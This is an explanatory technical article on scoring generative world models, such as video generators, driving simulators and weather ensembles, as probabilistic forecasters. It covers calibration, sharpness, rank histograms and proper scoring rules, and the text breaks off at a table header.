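# Scoring generative world models as probabilistic forecasters

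## World models that generate many possible futures

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts or generates what happens next in an environment, given an observation and often an action. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. The phrase is now used much more widely. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow definition from a broad one. Under the narrow definition, a world model must predict the consequences of actions well enough to support decisions. The broad definition includes any model that generates future states of the world, in pixels or in some other form, and covers three families of system that otherwise have little in common.

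Video generators are the most familiar of these models. They take a picture and a text prompt and produce a few seconds of video. Some, like Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generate frames in real time while a user steers. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator that Waymo built on Genie 3. The simulator produces camera and lidar images of streets.

Traffic simulators usually move cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a map as boxes, so that engineers can test a self-driving car against simulated road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set up a public competition for such simulators. It defined the task as building a "world model" that takes a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion and continues the scene for eight seconds with up to 128 road users. Part of the appeal is the chance to explore futures beyond the recorded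 ones, a point *Apollo World* (2026) makes about driving in general.

Learned weather models predict a later state of the atmosphere from its present state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs such a model, called AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. AIFS has a Single version, which produces one forecast, and an Ensemble version, which produces many.

A generative model can produce many possible futures from the same picture and prompt because it draws random numbers as it works. Changing the random seed produces a different video. Each generated future is called a rollout, and several rollouts from the same starting conditions form an ensemble.

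For example, a ball rolls down a ramp to a fork, where it goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A video generator receives a still image of the ball at the top and an instruction to release it. If the ball goes left in one rollout and right in the next, neither video is wrong. Testing whether the model has learned the correct probabilities requires generating many rollouts and checking whether the ball goes left in about 70% of them.

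### Why one starting point has several futures

At the scale of balls and ramps, physics is close to deterministic, so the ball's exact position, spin and release determine which way it goes. But an image has finite resolution, and a difference far smaller than a pixel can send the ball down the other channel. World Labs describes this gap with two terms from reinforcement learning. The *state* is the complete description of what is going on, and an *observation* is the partial view that reaches a camera or a person. Many states fit the same observation, and they can lead to different outcomes.

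How much the missing detail matters depends on the dynamics. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) simulated a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos in which one rod hangs from the end of another. They released it many times from nearly the same raised position, adding random errors with a standard deviation of half a degree to each of the two angles. The equations of motion contain no randomness, so the runs differ only because of these errors. For about the first second, the errors hardly matter, and one can predict which side the outer weight will be on. Between three and five seconds, its side is nearly unpredictable, with the chance of finding it on the left staying within 0.05 of one half.

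A street map and the last second of motion don't determine whether an approaching driver will yield or push through. Montali and colleagues note that simulators which replay the recorded movements of other cars get this badly wrong. When the self-driving car does something new, the replayed cars continue along their recorded paths, which makes them far more aggressive than real drivers.

Sometimes the people involved could see the cause of an event, but the data did not record it. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) describes a driver who slows down near a blind intersection. In a dataset that stores only boxes and lines, the car slows for no apparent reason. A model using such data has to treat the slowing as random, whereas a model with access to the raw laser scans might predict it. The number of possible futures therefore depends partly on what the observation $x$ includes,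 and a richer observation can rule some of them out.

### From rollouts to probabilities

Write $x$ for the observation, $a$ for the action and $\tau$ for a whole future: the sequence of frames, vehicle positions or weather maps. A world model $M$ then amounts to a conditional distribution

$$P_M(\tau \mid x, a),$$

its predictive distribution over futures. For video nobody can write this distribution out. A five-second clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 704 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of some 327 million numbers. Drawing samples is easy by comparison, since every rollout is one.

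To get from samples to a probability that means something, one needs to decide what counts as the same result. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, do this with an outcome map $g$, which assigns each future to one of a short list of outcomes. For the fork, $g(\tau)$ is "left" or "right". The model's probability for outcome $y$ is then the sum of the probabilities of all the futures that $g$ puts in that category:

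$$p_M(y \mid x, a) = \sum_{\tau \,:\, g(\tau) = y} P_M(\tau \mid x, a).$$

In practice, we estimate the model's probability of an outcome by counting rollouts. If 36 of 50 go left, the estimate is 36/50 = 0.72. When the model's true rate is 0.7, the standard error with 50 rollouts is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50} \approx 0.065$, so an estimate of 0.72 would be unsurprising from a model whose true rate was 0.65 or 0.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,100 rollouts. Generating video takes a lot of compute, and published tests use fewer rollouts per scene. Pu and colleagues use 50, and Sadeghi and colleagues use 32. More rollouts give a better estimate of what the model does but don't improve the model itself.

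Some rollouts have no outcome because, for example, the ball splits in two or melts into the ramp. Suppose that 4 of the 50 videos are unreadable for such reasons, 32 show the ball going left and 14 show it going right. Pu and colleagues would compute the left share among the readable videos, 32/46 or about 0.70, and report the failures separately. This is sensible, but the 0.70 describes only the readable videos.

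Weather services use the same method under other names. One ECMWF chart shows the probability that more than 25 mm of rain falls in 24 hours. Here $g$ sorts each simulated day into "above 25 mm" or "not above". If 18 of an ensemble's 51 forecasts are above 25 mm, the estimated probability is about 35 percent. In traffic, the outcome might be whether two cars collide, or a quantity such as speed.

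An outcome map deliberately discards nearly everything in the rollout, so it can hide physical errors. A ball that floats through the air to the left exit counts the same as one that rolls there. A model could get the 0.7 probability exactly right and still have terrible physics, so outcome probabilities can supplement checks on individual videos but not replace them.

### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

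The spread of an ensemble can come from two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty would remain for any model, however good, that had only $x$ and $a$ to go on. Only a better observation can reduce it, which for the fork might mean a high-speed close-up of the release. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model's training failed to settle, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

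Rollouts do not come with labels for the two. Take one model whose training has pinned down the ramp: the ball goes left 70 percent of the time. Take a second model that gives equal weight to two descriptions of the ramp, one with a left probability of 0.9 and one with 0.5. For the next ball its forecast is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.7.$$

Both models produce left-going and right-going videos in the same proportions, so no test on a single ball can separate them. Their forecasts for a second ball on the same ramp differ once both models have updated on seeing the first go left. The first model's forecast stays at 0.7. The second model should now lean towards the steeper description, which raises its forecast to $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2 + 0.5^2)/0.7 \approx 0.76$. A score for a one-ball forecast therefore reflects the total uncertainty, which combines randomness in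 the world with the model's ignorance. That is fine for many purposes, since anyone acting on the forecast faces the total uncertainty too.

A model's predictions may also show little spread where its knowledge is poor. A generator that sends the ball left in every video has a perfectly concentrated predictive distribution and is wrong about the fork. With video models in particular, changing the random seed doesn't guarantee that the resulting variety reflects what the model got wrong. Weather centres introduce variation more deliberately. *30 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (2022) describes two separate sources in the centre's ensemble. ECMWF makes small changes to the starting conditions because observations of the atmosphere are imperfect. Since 1998, it has also randomly adjusted how the model represents small-scale processes such as clouds, because the equations are imperfect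 too.

### What to compare a forecast with

Most datasets contain one recorded future for each starting point, which is a single draw from the distribution of possible futures. Suppose a ball goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the recording shows it going right. This is only weak evidence against a model that forecasts those probabilities, and a model that sends every ball right would match the recording. Montali and colleagues face this problem with traffic. They define realistic behaviour as behaviour that matches the actual distribution of driving, and note that nobody has a formula for that distribution, only samples from it. Their test set has 44,920 scenarios with one recorded continuation each. No single scenario can show whether a simulator's probabilities are right, so the evidence has to come from many scenarios together.

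The true probabilities are occasionally known. A fair die has six equally likely faces by symmetry, and a careful simulation can provide the odds for a pendulum. Researchers can then test a model on a single scene by generating an ensemble of futures, counting the outcomes, and comparing their frequencies with the known probabilities. CaliBench and half of PAWBench work this way, which limits their scenes mostly to toys and games of chance. The other half of PAWBench covers events such as flipping a bottle, for which Pu and colleagues could list the possible outcomes but could not assign defensible probabilities. For these events, PAWBench tests only whether the model ever generates each outcome.

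Researchers evaluate world models in three main ways. They can measure the distance between a rollout and the recorded future, in pixels or in metres. They can ask a person or another model which of two outputs is better. Or they can treat an ensemble of rollouts as a forecast and score the whole distribution against many recorded futures or a reference distribution.

### How weather forecasting moved to ensembles

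Meteorologists routinely score the distribution because they had to stop relying on single forecasts. When ECMWF began operations in 1979, it ran its model once per forecast, from the best available estimate of the current atmosphere. Edward Lorenz had shown in 1963, with a small set of equations, that tiny errors in the starting conditions can grow until a forecast is worthless. But experiments in the 1960s suggested that this would take about two weeks on average, so forecasts for the coming days seemed reliable.

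The physicist Tim Palmer, who had a leading role in building the ECMWF ensemble, explains in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2018) that error growth in a nonlinear system depends on the system's state. A model that forecasts well on average may therefore produce a forecast that stays good for a week on some days and one that fails almost at once on others. In October 1987, forecasters failed to predict an exceptionally violent storm that struck southern England. Palmer thinks a higher-resolution model would not necessarily have helped, since it may also resolve more of the instability that makes errors grow.

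Some of Palmer's colleagues objected that an ensemble uses computer time that could go into one better forecast, and some doubted that anyone could use probabilities in practice. One alternative that needed less computing was to predict how reliable today's single forecast would be. Palmer replies that a warning like "this forecast of a calm day may be wrong" would not have led anyone in 1987 to expect hurricane-force gusts. Another idea was to average several runs. Averaging tends to lower the root-mean-square error, but it also smooths away the extreme events that people most need to hear about, so a forecast can become less useful even as its error falls.

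Weather centres eventually adopted ensembles. The UK Met Office began in November 1985 with monthly forecasts from seven runs, with starting points twelve hours apart. Forecasters grouped the seven weather patterns into clusters and derived probabilities from the clusters, effectively producing an outcome map. ECMWF followed in December 1992, at about the same time as the US national centre, with 33 members for forecasts up to ten days ahead. The standard later became 51 members, according to ECMWF's *Twenty-five years of ensemble forecasting*. In May 2026, ECMWF removed the duplication between its old single forecast and the ensemble's control run, the member that starts from the unaltered best guess of current conditions (ECMWF, 2026).

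Some of the tools for judging such forecasts are older than ensembles. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) when forecast probabilities still came from a person's judgement. Ensembles later made the specialist question of how to judge probabilistic forecasts an everyday one, and Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) report high demand for assessment methods in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*. Meteorologists also have an advantage over most builders of video models because they issue forecasts every day and learn the outcomes within days. This lets them check calibration over thousands of cases, that is, whether events with a forecast probability of 0.7 happened about 70 percent of the time. ECMWF tracks its ensemble with a score that grades the whole distribution of a quantity such as temperature. By that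 measure, the range of its useful forecasts has grown by about a day and a half per decade.

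## Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, the events to which they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and so on for every probability they use. For the ball at the fork, write $q$ for the forecast probability of left, and let $Y = 1$ if the ball goes left and $Y = 0$ if it goes right. Calibration then means

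$$P(Y = 1 \mid q) = q \quad \text{for every value of } q \text{ in use.}$$

Meteorologists often call this property reliability. For forecasts of a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) uses a broader definition, under which a forecast is calibrated if the observation is indistinguishable from a random draw from the predictive distribution.

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. A forecast of 18 to 20 degrees is sharper than one of 10 to 28 degrees, and a 90% forecast that a ball will roll left is sharper than a 60% forecast. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so we can measure it before the outcome is known, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which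 means preferring the sharpest of the calibrated forecasters.

A single ball can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration is about frequencies. One ball can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. With 100 balls and a 70% forecast for each, the standard error of the observed share is about 4.6 percentage points. A share of 50% would be strong evidence of miscalibration, while 65% would be unremarkable. Even a large test can't rule out small errors, so *Forecast evaluation I* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) describes the aim as detecting miscalibration rather than proving calibration.

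### Forks that tilt

Suppose half of all forks visibly tilt left, and 90% of balls go left at those forks. The other half visibly tilt right, and 10% of balls go left there. Out of 1,000 balls, about 450 + 50 = 500 go left. Three people forecast the chance that each ball goes left. The first always says 50%. The second looks at the tilt and says 90% or 10%. The third also looks at the tilt but says 100% or 0%.

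| Forecaster | Forecast for left | Share that went left | Variance of the forecast, $q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 90% on left tilts, 10% on right tilts | 90% and 10% | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 100% on left tilts, 0% on right tilts | 90% and 10% | 0 |

The 50% forecaster is calibrated because half the balls go left, but its forecast doesn't help anyone who can see the ramp. The 90/10 forecaster is also calibrated, and much sharper. The 100/0 forecaster is the sharpest but is overconfident, because one ball in ten goes in the direction that the forecaster gave zero probability.

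A video generator can behave like any of the three. If it ignores the tilt, half of its balls go left on every ramp. If it follows the tilt in every rollout, it has collapsed to the more likely outcome, and someone watching the videos one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Sharpness has no value by itself. A forecaster who mixes up left and right, and says 10% for the left-tilting forks and 90% for the others, is as sharp as the 90/10 forecaster but badly wrong.

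For yes-or-no events, a short argument shows why the principle picks out the right forecaster. If a calibrated forecaster says 60% for some group of forks, the true probabilities in that group must average 60%. Averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle, so it can raise the average variance $q(1-q)$ but never lower it. A calibrated forecaster can therefore match the true probabilities but cannot be sharper than them. These probabilities are "true" given what one can observe, so somebody with a high-speed close-up of the release could be calibrated and sharper than the 90/10 forecaster. The argument is harder for numerical quantities because calibration has several definitions, none of which implies the others, and Gneiting and colleagues offered the principle for that case as a conjecture.

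Sharpness is also harder to measure when there are more than two outcomes. Common measures are the variance, the entropy, and the width of an interval that holds, say, 90% of the probability. Variance can mislead even at the fork. If the exits are a metre apart, a 50/50 forecast of the ball's final position has a standard deviation of half a metre, the same as a forecast spread evenly over 1.73 metres, even though the 50/50 forecast allows only two positions. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) proposes a measure that depends only on the probabilities, not on where the outcomes lie. It runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for certainty. With four possible outcomes, an even split between two of them scores 0.67, and a 75/25 split scores 0.83.

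### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration for yes-or-no events. It groups many forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

The 50% forecaster has a single point in the middle of the diagonal. The 90/10 forecaster has two points on the diagonal, near its ends, and the distance between them reflects the extra sharpness. The 100/0 forecaster has points at (0, 0.1) and (1, 0.9), so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

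The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ forecasts, with average forecast $\bar q_m$ and observed share $\bar y_m$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m - \bar q_m\right|.$$

The ECE of the 100/0 forecaster is $\tfrac12|0.9 - 1| + \tfrac12|0.1 - 0| = 0.1$. The other two forecasters both have an ECE of zero, even though one is useful and the other is useless. ECE also depends on the bins. If all of the 100/0 forecaster's predictions go into one wide bin, the average forecast and the observed share are both 50%, so its ECE falls to zero.

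A different problem is that small ensembles can make a calibrated world model look overconfident on the diagram. If a model sends the ball left with probability 0.7 at forks where 70% of real balls go left, and its forecast is estimated from ten rollouts each time, then nine or ten of the rollouts will go left by chance in about 15% of cases. The estimated forecast in those cases will be 90% or 100%, but the real balls will still go left only 70% of the time.

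### Probability integral transforms and rank histograms

A reliability diagram can assess a numerical forecast only at a chosen threshold, such as 25 mm of rain. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole forecast distribution. The PIT value is $F(y)$, the probability that the forecast gives to values at or below the observed outcome $y$. For example, if a traffic simulator gives a probability of 0.25 to a car's speed at a junction being at or below 18 km/h, and the car's actual speed is 18 km/h, the PIT value is 0.25.

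For calibrated forecasts, a histogram of the PIT values from many such cases is flat, because the outcome should land in each tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time.

The shape of the histogram gives a clue to what has gone wrong. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compared them with forecasts that were wrong in known ways:

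- A forecast with standard deviation 0.75 has too little spread and produces a U shape. By calculation, 34% of outcomes land in the two outermost tenths of the forecast, where 20% should.
- A forecast with standard deviation 2 has too much spread and produces a hump. Only 1% of outcomes land in the outermost tenths.
- A forecast with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 produces a slope. About 22% of outcomes land in the lowest tenth and under 4% in the highest.

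World models provide rollouts but no formula for $F$, so the practical version of the PIT is the rank histogram, which several groups of meteorologists proposed independently in the 1990s. To build one, we take the car's speed from each of nine rollouts, add the recorded speed, and sort the ten numbers from lowest to highest. We then note the position of the recorded speed, from 1 to 10, breaking ties at random. We repeat this for many scenes and count how often each position occurs. If the recorded future is one more draw from the model's distribution, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat. The U, the hump and the slope mean the same as before.

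With 51 ensemble members, as at ECMWF, there are 52 possible positions for the observation among the ranked members. The observation should fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 of 52 cases, or about 4%. If it does so in 20% of cases, the ensemble is probably too narrow.

### Spread against error

A cruder check compares two averages over many cases: the variance of the ensemble, and the squared error of the ensemble's mean. If the outcome is one more draw from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, then the mean of $K$ rollouts has an expected squared error of

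$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

so for a large ensemble the two averages should agree. For the fork, count left as 1 and right as 0. A model with the correct 0.7 has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Its squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ when the ball goes left and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ when it goes right, which averages $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. A model that sends every ball left has a variance of 0 and an average squared error of 0.3. (For yes-or-no events, this squared error is the score that Brier proposed in 1950.)

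A model can pass this check and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose a generator sends half its balls left at a fork where the true probability of going left is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.25 whichever way the ball goes, and its variance is also 0.25, so spread and error match. A reliability diagram would show the mistake, because the forecast is 50% and the observed frequency is 70%. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) reports that some of the forecasting literature uses "reliability" to mean that an ensemble passes a rank-histogram or spread-error test, while some uses it to mean that event probabilities match observed frequencies.

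Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error. The fork is an extreme case, because a perfect model's spread is always 0.21 while its squared error is either 0.09 or 0.49, so the spread gives no indication of which error will occur. The correlation should be stronger when the spread varies a lot from day to day. Whitaker and Loughe expect the spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or unusually small.

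### When a flat histogram misleads

Flat histograms are necessary for good forecasts but don't guarantee them. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill made this point in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), and Gneiting and colleagues extended it with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Here $\mu$ represents everything a good meteorologist could know about today's atmosphere. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the correct distribution.

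The "unfocused" forecaster also knows $\mu$ but puts half of the probability on a second bell curve, one unit to the left or right, and picks the side by a coin toss. Every one of these forecasts is wrong, but the PIT histogram is flat because the errors cancel exactly over all the rounds. Too many outcomes land in the low part of the forecast when the second curve is on the right, and in the high part when it is on the left.

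Hamill's example has three biased student forecasters who take turns at random. One forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the spread too wide. Their combined histogram isn't perfectly flat, but the difference is too small to see by eye.

A U-shaped rank histogram usually indicates too little spread, but Hamill notes that it can also come from a bias that changes with the situation, such as forecasts that are too warm on some days and too cold on others. Measurement errors in the observations also distort the shape. A significance test needs cases far enough apart in time and space to be independent, so 500 clips from one afternoon's drive carry less information than 500 independent clips.

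A forecaster can be calibrated on average without being calibrated in each situation. The 50% forecaster is calibrated over all the forks, but on the left-tilting forks it still assigns a 50% chance to left, while 90% of the balls go left. Splitting the cases by something visible beforehand, such as the tilt, and checking each group separately exposes this miscalibration. The unfocused forecaster fails the same check when the rounds are sorted by the position of the extra curve.

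Gneiting and colleagues define a strict version, "complete" calibration, which requires the forecasts to be calibrated on every subsequence of cases. No finite test can check that, since the groups soon become too small. A test of a driving simulator might at least separate day from night and junctions with traffic lights from those without. Sadeghi and colleagues define calibration for a single scene, the smallest possible group. They call a video model calibrated if its outcome frequencies in that scene match the true ones, which they can test only because they know the true frequencies.

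### Diversity and confidence

Diversity is easier to measure than calibration, and the two are easily confused. VBench, a widely used suite of tests for video generators, includes a metric that detects near-identical generations. Sadeghi and colleagues object that a diverse model can still have badly wrong probabilities. A simple measure of diversity at the fork is the chance that two rollouts end differently, which is $2q(1-q)$ if the model sends the ball left with probability $q$. A model with the correct probability of 0.7 scores 0.42, but so does a model that reverses the odds and gives left 0.3. A model that sends half its balls each way gets the highest possible score, 0.5, even though its probabilities are also wrong. Diversity metrics are still useful for detecting a generator that produces the same video every time.

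Some researchers use "calibrated" differently, to describe a measure of uncertainty that accompanies a generated video. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) introduced S-QUBED, a method that gives each text prompt an uncertainty value. A language model writes ten versions of the prompt, each more specific than the original, and the video model generates ten videos from each version. S-QUBED treats the spread among the rewritten prompts as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread among videos from the same rewritten prompt as epistemic uncertainty, then adds the two. By the chain rule for entropy, that sum is the joint uncertainty about the rewritten prompt and the video, which need not equal the uncertainty about the video alone.

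These labels would not fit the fork. If the rewritten prompts don't specify the exit, a correct mixture of left and right videos counts as a lack of knowledge in the model, even though the randomness comes from the ramp.

In that work, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar tested calibration by measuring the rank correlation between a prompt's uncertainty and the generated video's similarity to the recorded one, as judged by CLIP, a model that compares the content of images. For NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, the correlation was negative on two collections of videos, at the 99% confidence level on one and only 89.9% on the other. A rank correlation depends only on order, so multiplying every uncertainty value by ten would leave it unchanged. It can therefore show that the values are informative, but not that any probability is right.

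*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method that adds a small network to a model that generates videos of robot arms. For each small patch of a generated video, in the model's compressed representation, the network estimates the probability that the patch lies within a chosen distance of the recorded video. One can check these probabilities with an ordinary reliability diagram. On 83 test recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot videos, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073 and the largest gap in any bin was 0.174. In a separate test with a different robot arm, on 50 recordings with unfamiliar features such as new lighting or background objects, the ECE was about 0.1.

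These numbers are respectable, but they concern the event "this patch matches the recording", and a model can be well calibrated on that event even if its predictive distribution is useless. Suppose a ball goes left 70% of the time, a generator always sends it left, and C3 assigns 70% confidence to the patches that show the ball. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though the generator never produces the other outcome. If a generator had the correct odds, its left-going videos would deserve 70% confidence and its right-going ones 30%, so a confidence map would mark the ball in a right-going video as doubtful when nothing is wrong with it. C3 estimates how far to trust a single video, which is useful for a robot that has generated only one.

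Mei, Yin and colleagues also generated several videos and used the variance between them to measure uncertainty. This variance correlated with the error slightly more strongly than C3's confidence did (0.42 against −0.36, which is negative because confidence should fall as error rises). However, C3 needs only one generation.

### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

A forecast for the next half second should usually be sharper than one for five seconds ahead. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) builds this expectation into the training of a world model called HAUWM (Horizon-cAlibrated Uncertainty World Model). The model first learns from videos with no record of the actions taken. Wan and colleagues argue that training a model to predict a single future from such videos is a mistake, because the same scene can continue in many ways depending on what someone does next.

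HAUWM instead uses a probabilistic ensemble, which in machine learning usually means several predictors used together. It predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an extra term in the training loss encourages the variance of the predictions to grow with the distance.

Forecast variance should grow with the horizon for a double pendulum, whose position is nearly certain for about a second and almost unpredictable after three. For a marble dropped into a bowl, the variance should eventually shrink, because the marble's position is hard to predict after half a second, but after a minute it is at the bottom. Even when the variance should grow, it has to grow at the right rate. The direct test would be to compare spread with error, or to draw a rank histogram, separately at each horizon.

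Wan and colleagues' main result is that HAUWM, after further training on specific tasks, significantly outperformed earlier methods on MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk, three sets of simulated robotics and movement tasks. This is good evidence that the method helps a controller, but it is indirect evidence of calibration, because a variance that grows too fast or too slowly could still help a controller by making it rely less on distant predictions.

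## Proper scoring rules

Calibration and sharpness are separate properties, and comparing models is easier with one number that reflects both. A scoring rule provides such a number. It takes a forecast distribution and the outcome that occurred and returns a score, where lower is better. (Signs differ between papers: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better.)

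A distribution can be scored even though only one future happened. One ball is weak evidence about a forecast of 0.7, but an average over many balls is much more informative.

The Brier score is $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability of left and $y$ is 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. As the comparison of spread and error showed, the correct forecast of 0.7 averages 0.21 on this score, while a model that sends every ball left averages 0.30. On any one ball, "always left" has a 70% chance of getting the better score, because it scores a perfect 0 whenever the ball goes left. Its chance of having the better average score is 15% after ten balls and below 0.1% after 100.

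The method also works when no two situations are alike. The expected average score is the average of the expected scores, so a model minimises it by getting the probabilities right in each situation. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general theorem. If a score is strictly proper, its expected value over all situations is lowest only when, in essentially every situation, the forecast matches the true distribution given what the forecaster can observe. A dataset with one recorded future for each of 44,920 traffic scenes can therefore help to rank simulators by the accuracy of their probabilities, even though no scene repeats.

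### What makes a score proper

The property in question is strict propriety. Let $p$ be the true probability of left, and let $\bar S(q, p)$ be the expected score of a forecast $q$ when the true probability is $p$. A scoring rule is proper if

$$\bar S(p, p) \le \bar S(q, p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

so that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The definition for more complicated outcomes is the same, with whole distributions in place of $p$ and $q$.

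Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that dishonest forecasters could not exploit. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

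The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. At the fork, the expected score is $0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$, which gives 0.21 for the honest forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of one half, and 0.30 for "always left". Because the penalty is the square of the error, small errors add very little to the score. A forecast of 0.65 adds only 0.0025, and a difference that small would take about 1,300 balls to reach two standard errors.

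Some scores that sound reasonable are not proper. Suppose forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. At the fork, an honest forecaster averages $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ points per ball, while one who always forecasts 100% for left averages 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery describe this "linear score" as intuitively appealing but say it encourages overconfidence.

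Another simple approach is to count how often the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs. This zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, but other forecasts can match it. If left occurs 70% of the time, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 for left all make it the more likely outcome, so all three are right 70% of the time.

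The Brier score also has a geometric explanation that extends to every other proper score. For a fixed forecast $q$, the expected score plotted against the true probability $p$ is a straight line, tangent to the curve $p(1-p)$ at $p = q$. The curve bends downwards, so it lies below all of its tangent lines. The honest forecast therefore has the lowest expected score, because its tangent meets the curve at the true probability and the tangent for any other forecast is above the curve there. Any other curve that bends downwards gives a proper score by the same construction, subject to technical conditions. Gneiting and Raftery prove this for general outcomes, along with the converse that every proper score arises this way.

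### The logarithmic score

One such curve is the entropy, $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which leads to the logarithmic score. This score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred:

$$S_{\log}(q, y) = \begin{cases} -\ln q & \text{if the ball goes left,} \\ -\ln(1-q) & \text{if it goes right.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Forecasting $q$ when the true probability is $p$ raises the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, which is zero only when $q = p$. Minimising the logarithmic score on training data is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit statistical models.

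At the fork, the honest forecast has an expected logarithmic score of 0.61, a forecast of one half has 0.69, and a forecast of 0.99 has 1.39. "Always left" has an infinite expected score because it gives zero probability to a ball going right, which sometimes happens. The last two forecasts have nearly equal expected Brier scores, 0.294 and 0.300.

This severity causes a practical problem for world models, whose forecasts have to come from counting rollouts. Suppose a model has the correct probabilities and generates ten rollouts per fork. All ten go left in about 3% of cases, and if the real ball then goes right, the score is infinite. Over many forks, even a perfect model will almost certainly get an infinite score. Adding a small count to every outcome or fitting a smooth curve to the rollouts avoids this, but the score then also depends on that choice. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen mention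 an alternative for numerical quantities, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which needs only the ensemble's mean and variance. It can't detect errors in other features of the forecast, such as the number of peaks.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

At the tilted forks, where 90% of balls follow the tilt, the forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way the ball goes. The 90/10 forecaster averages $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. The overconfident 100/0 forecaster is wrong one time in ten and averages 0.10, which is far better than the calibrated forecaster who ignores the tilt.

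A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where these numbers come from. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, give it in this form. Group the $N$ cases by forecast. Let $f_k$ be the $k$-th forecast value, $n_k$ the number of times it occurs, $\bar y_k$ the share of those balls that went left, and $\bar y$ the overall share. Then the average Brier score equals

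$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, so here it is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for every forecaster.

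| Forecast on left and right tilts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
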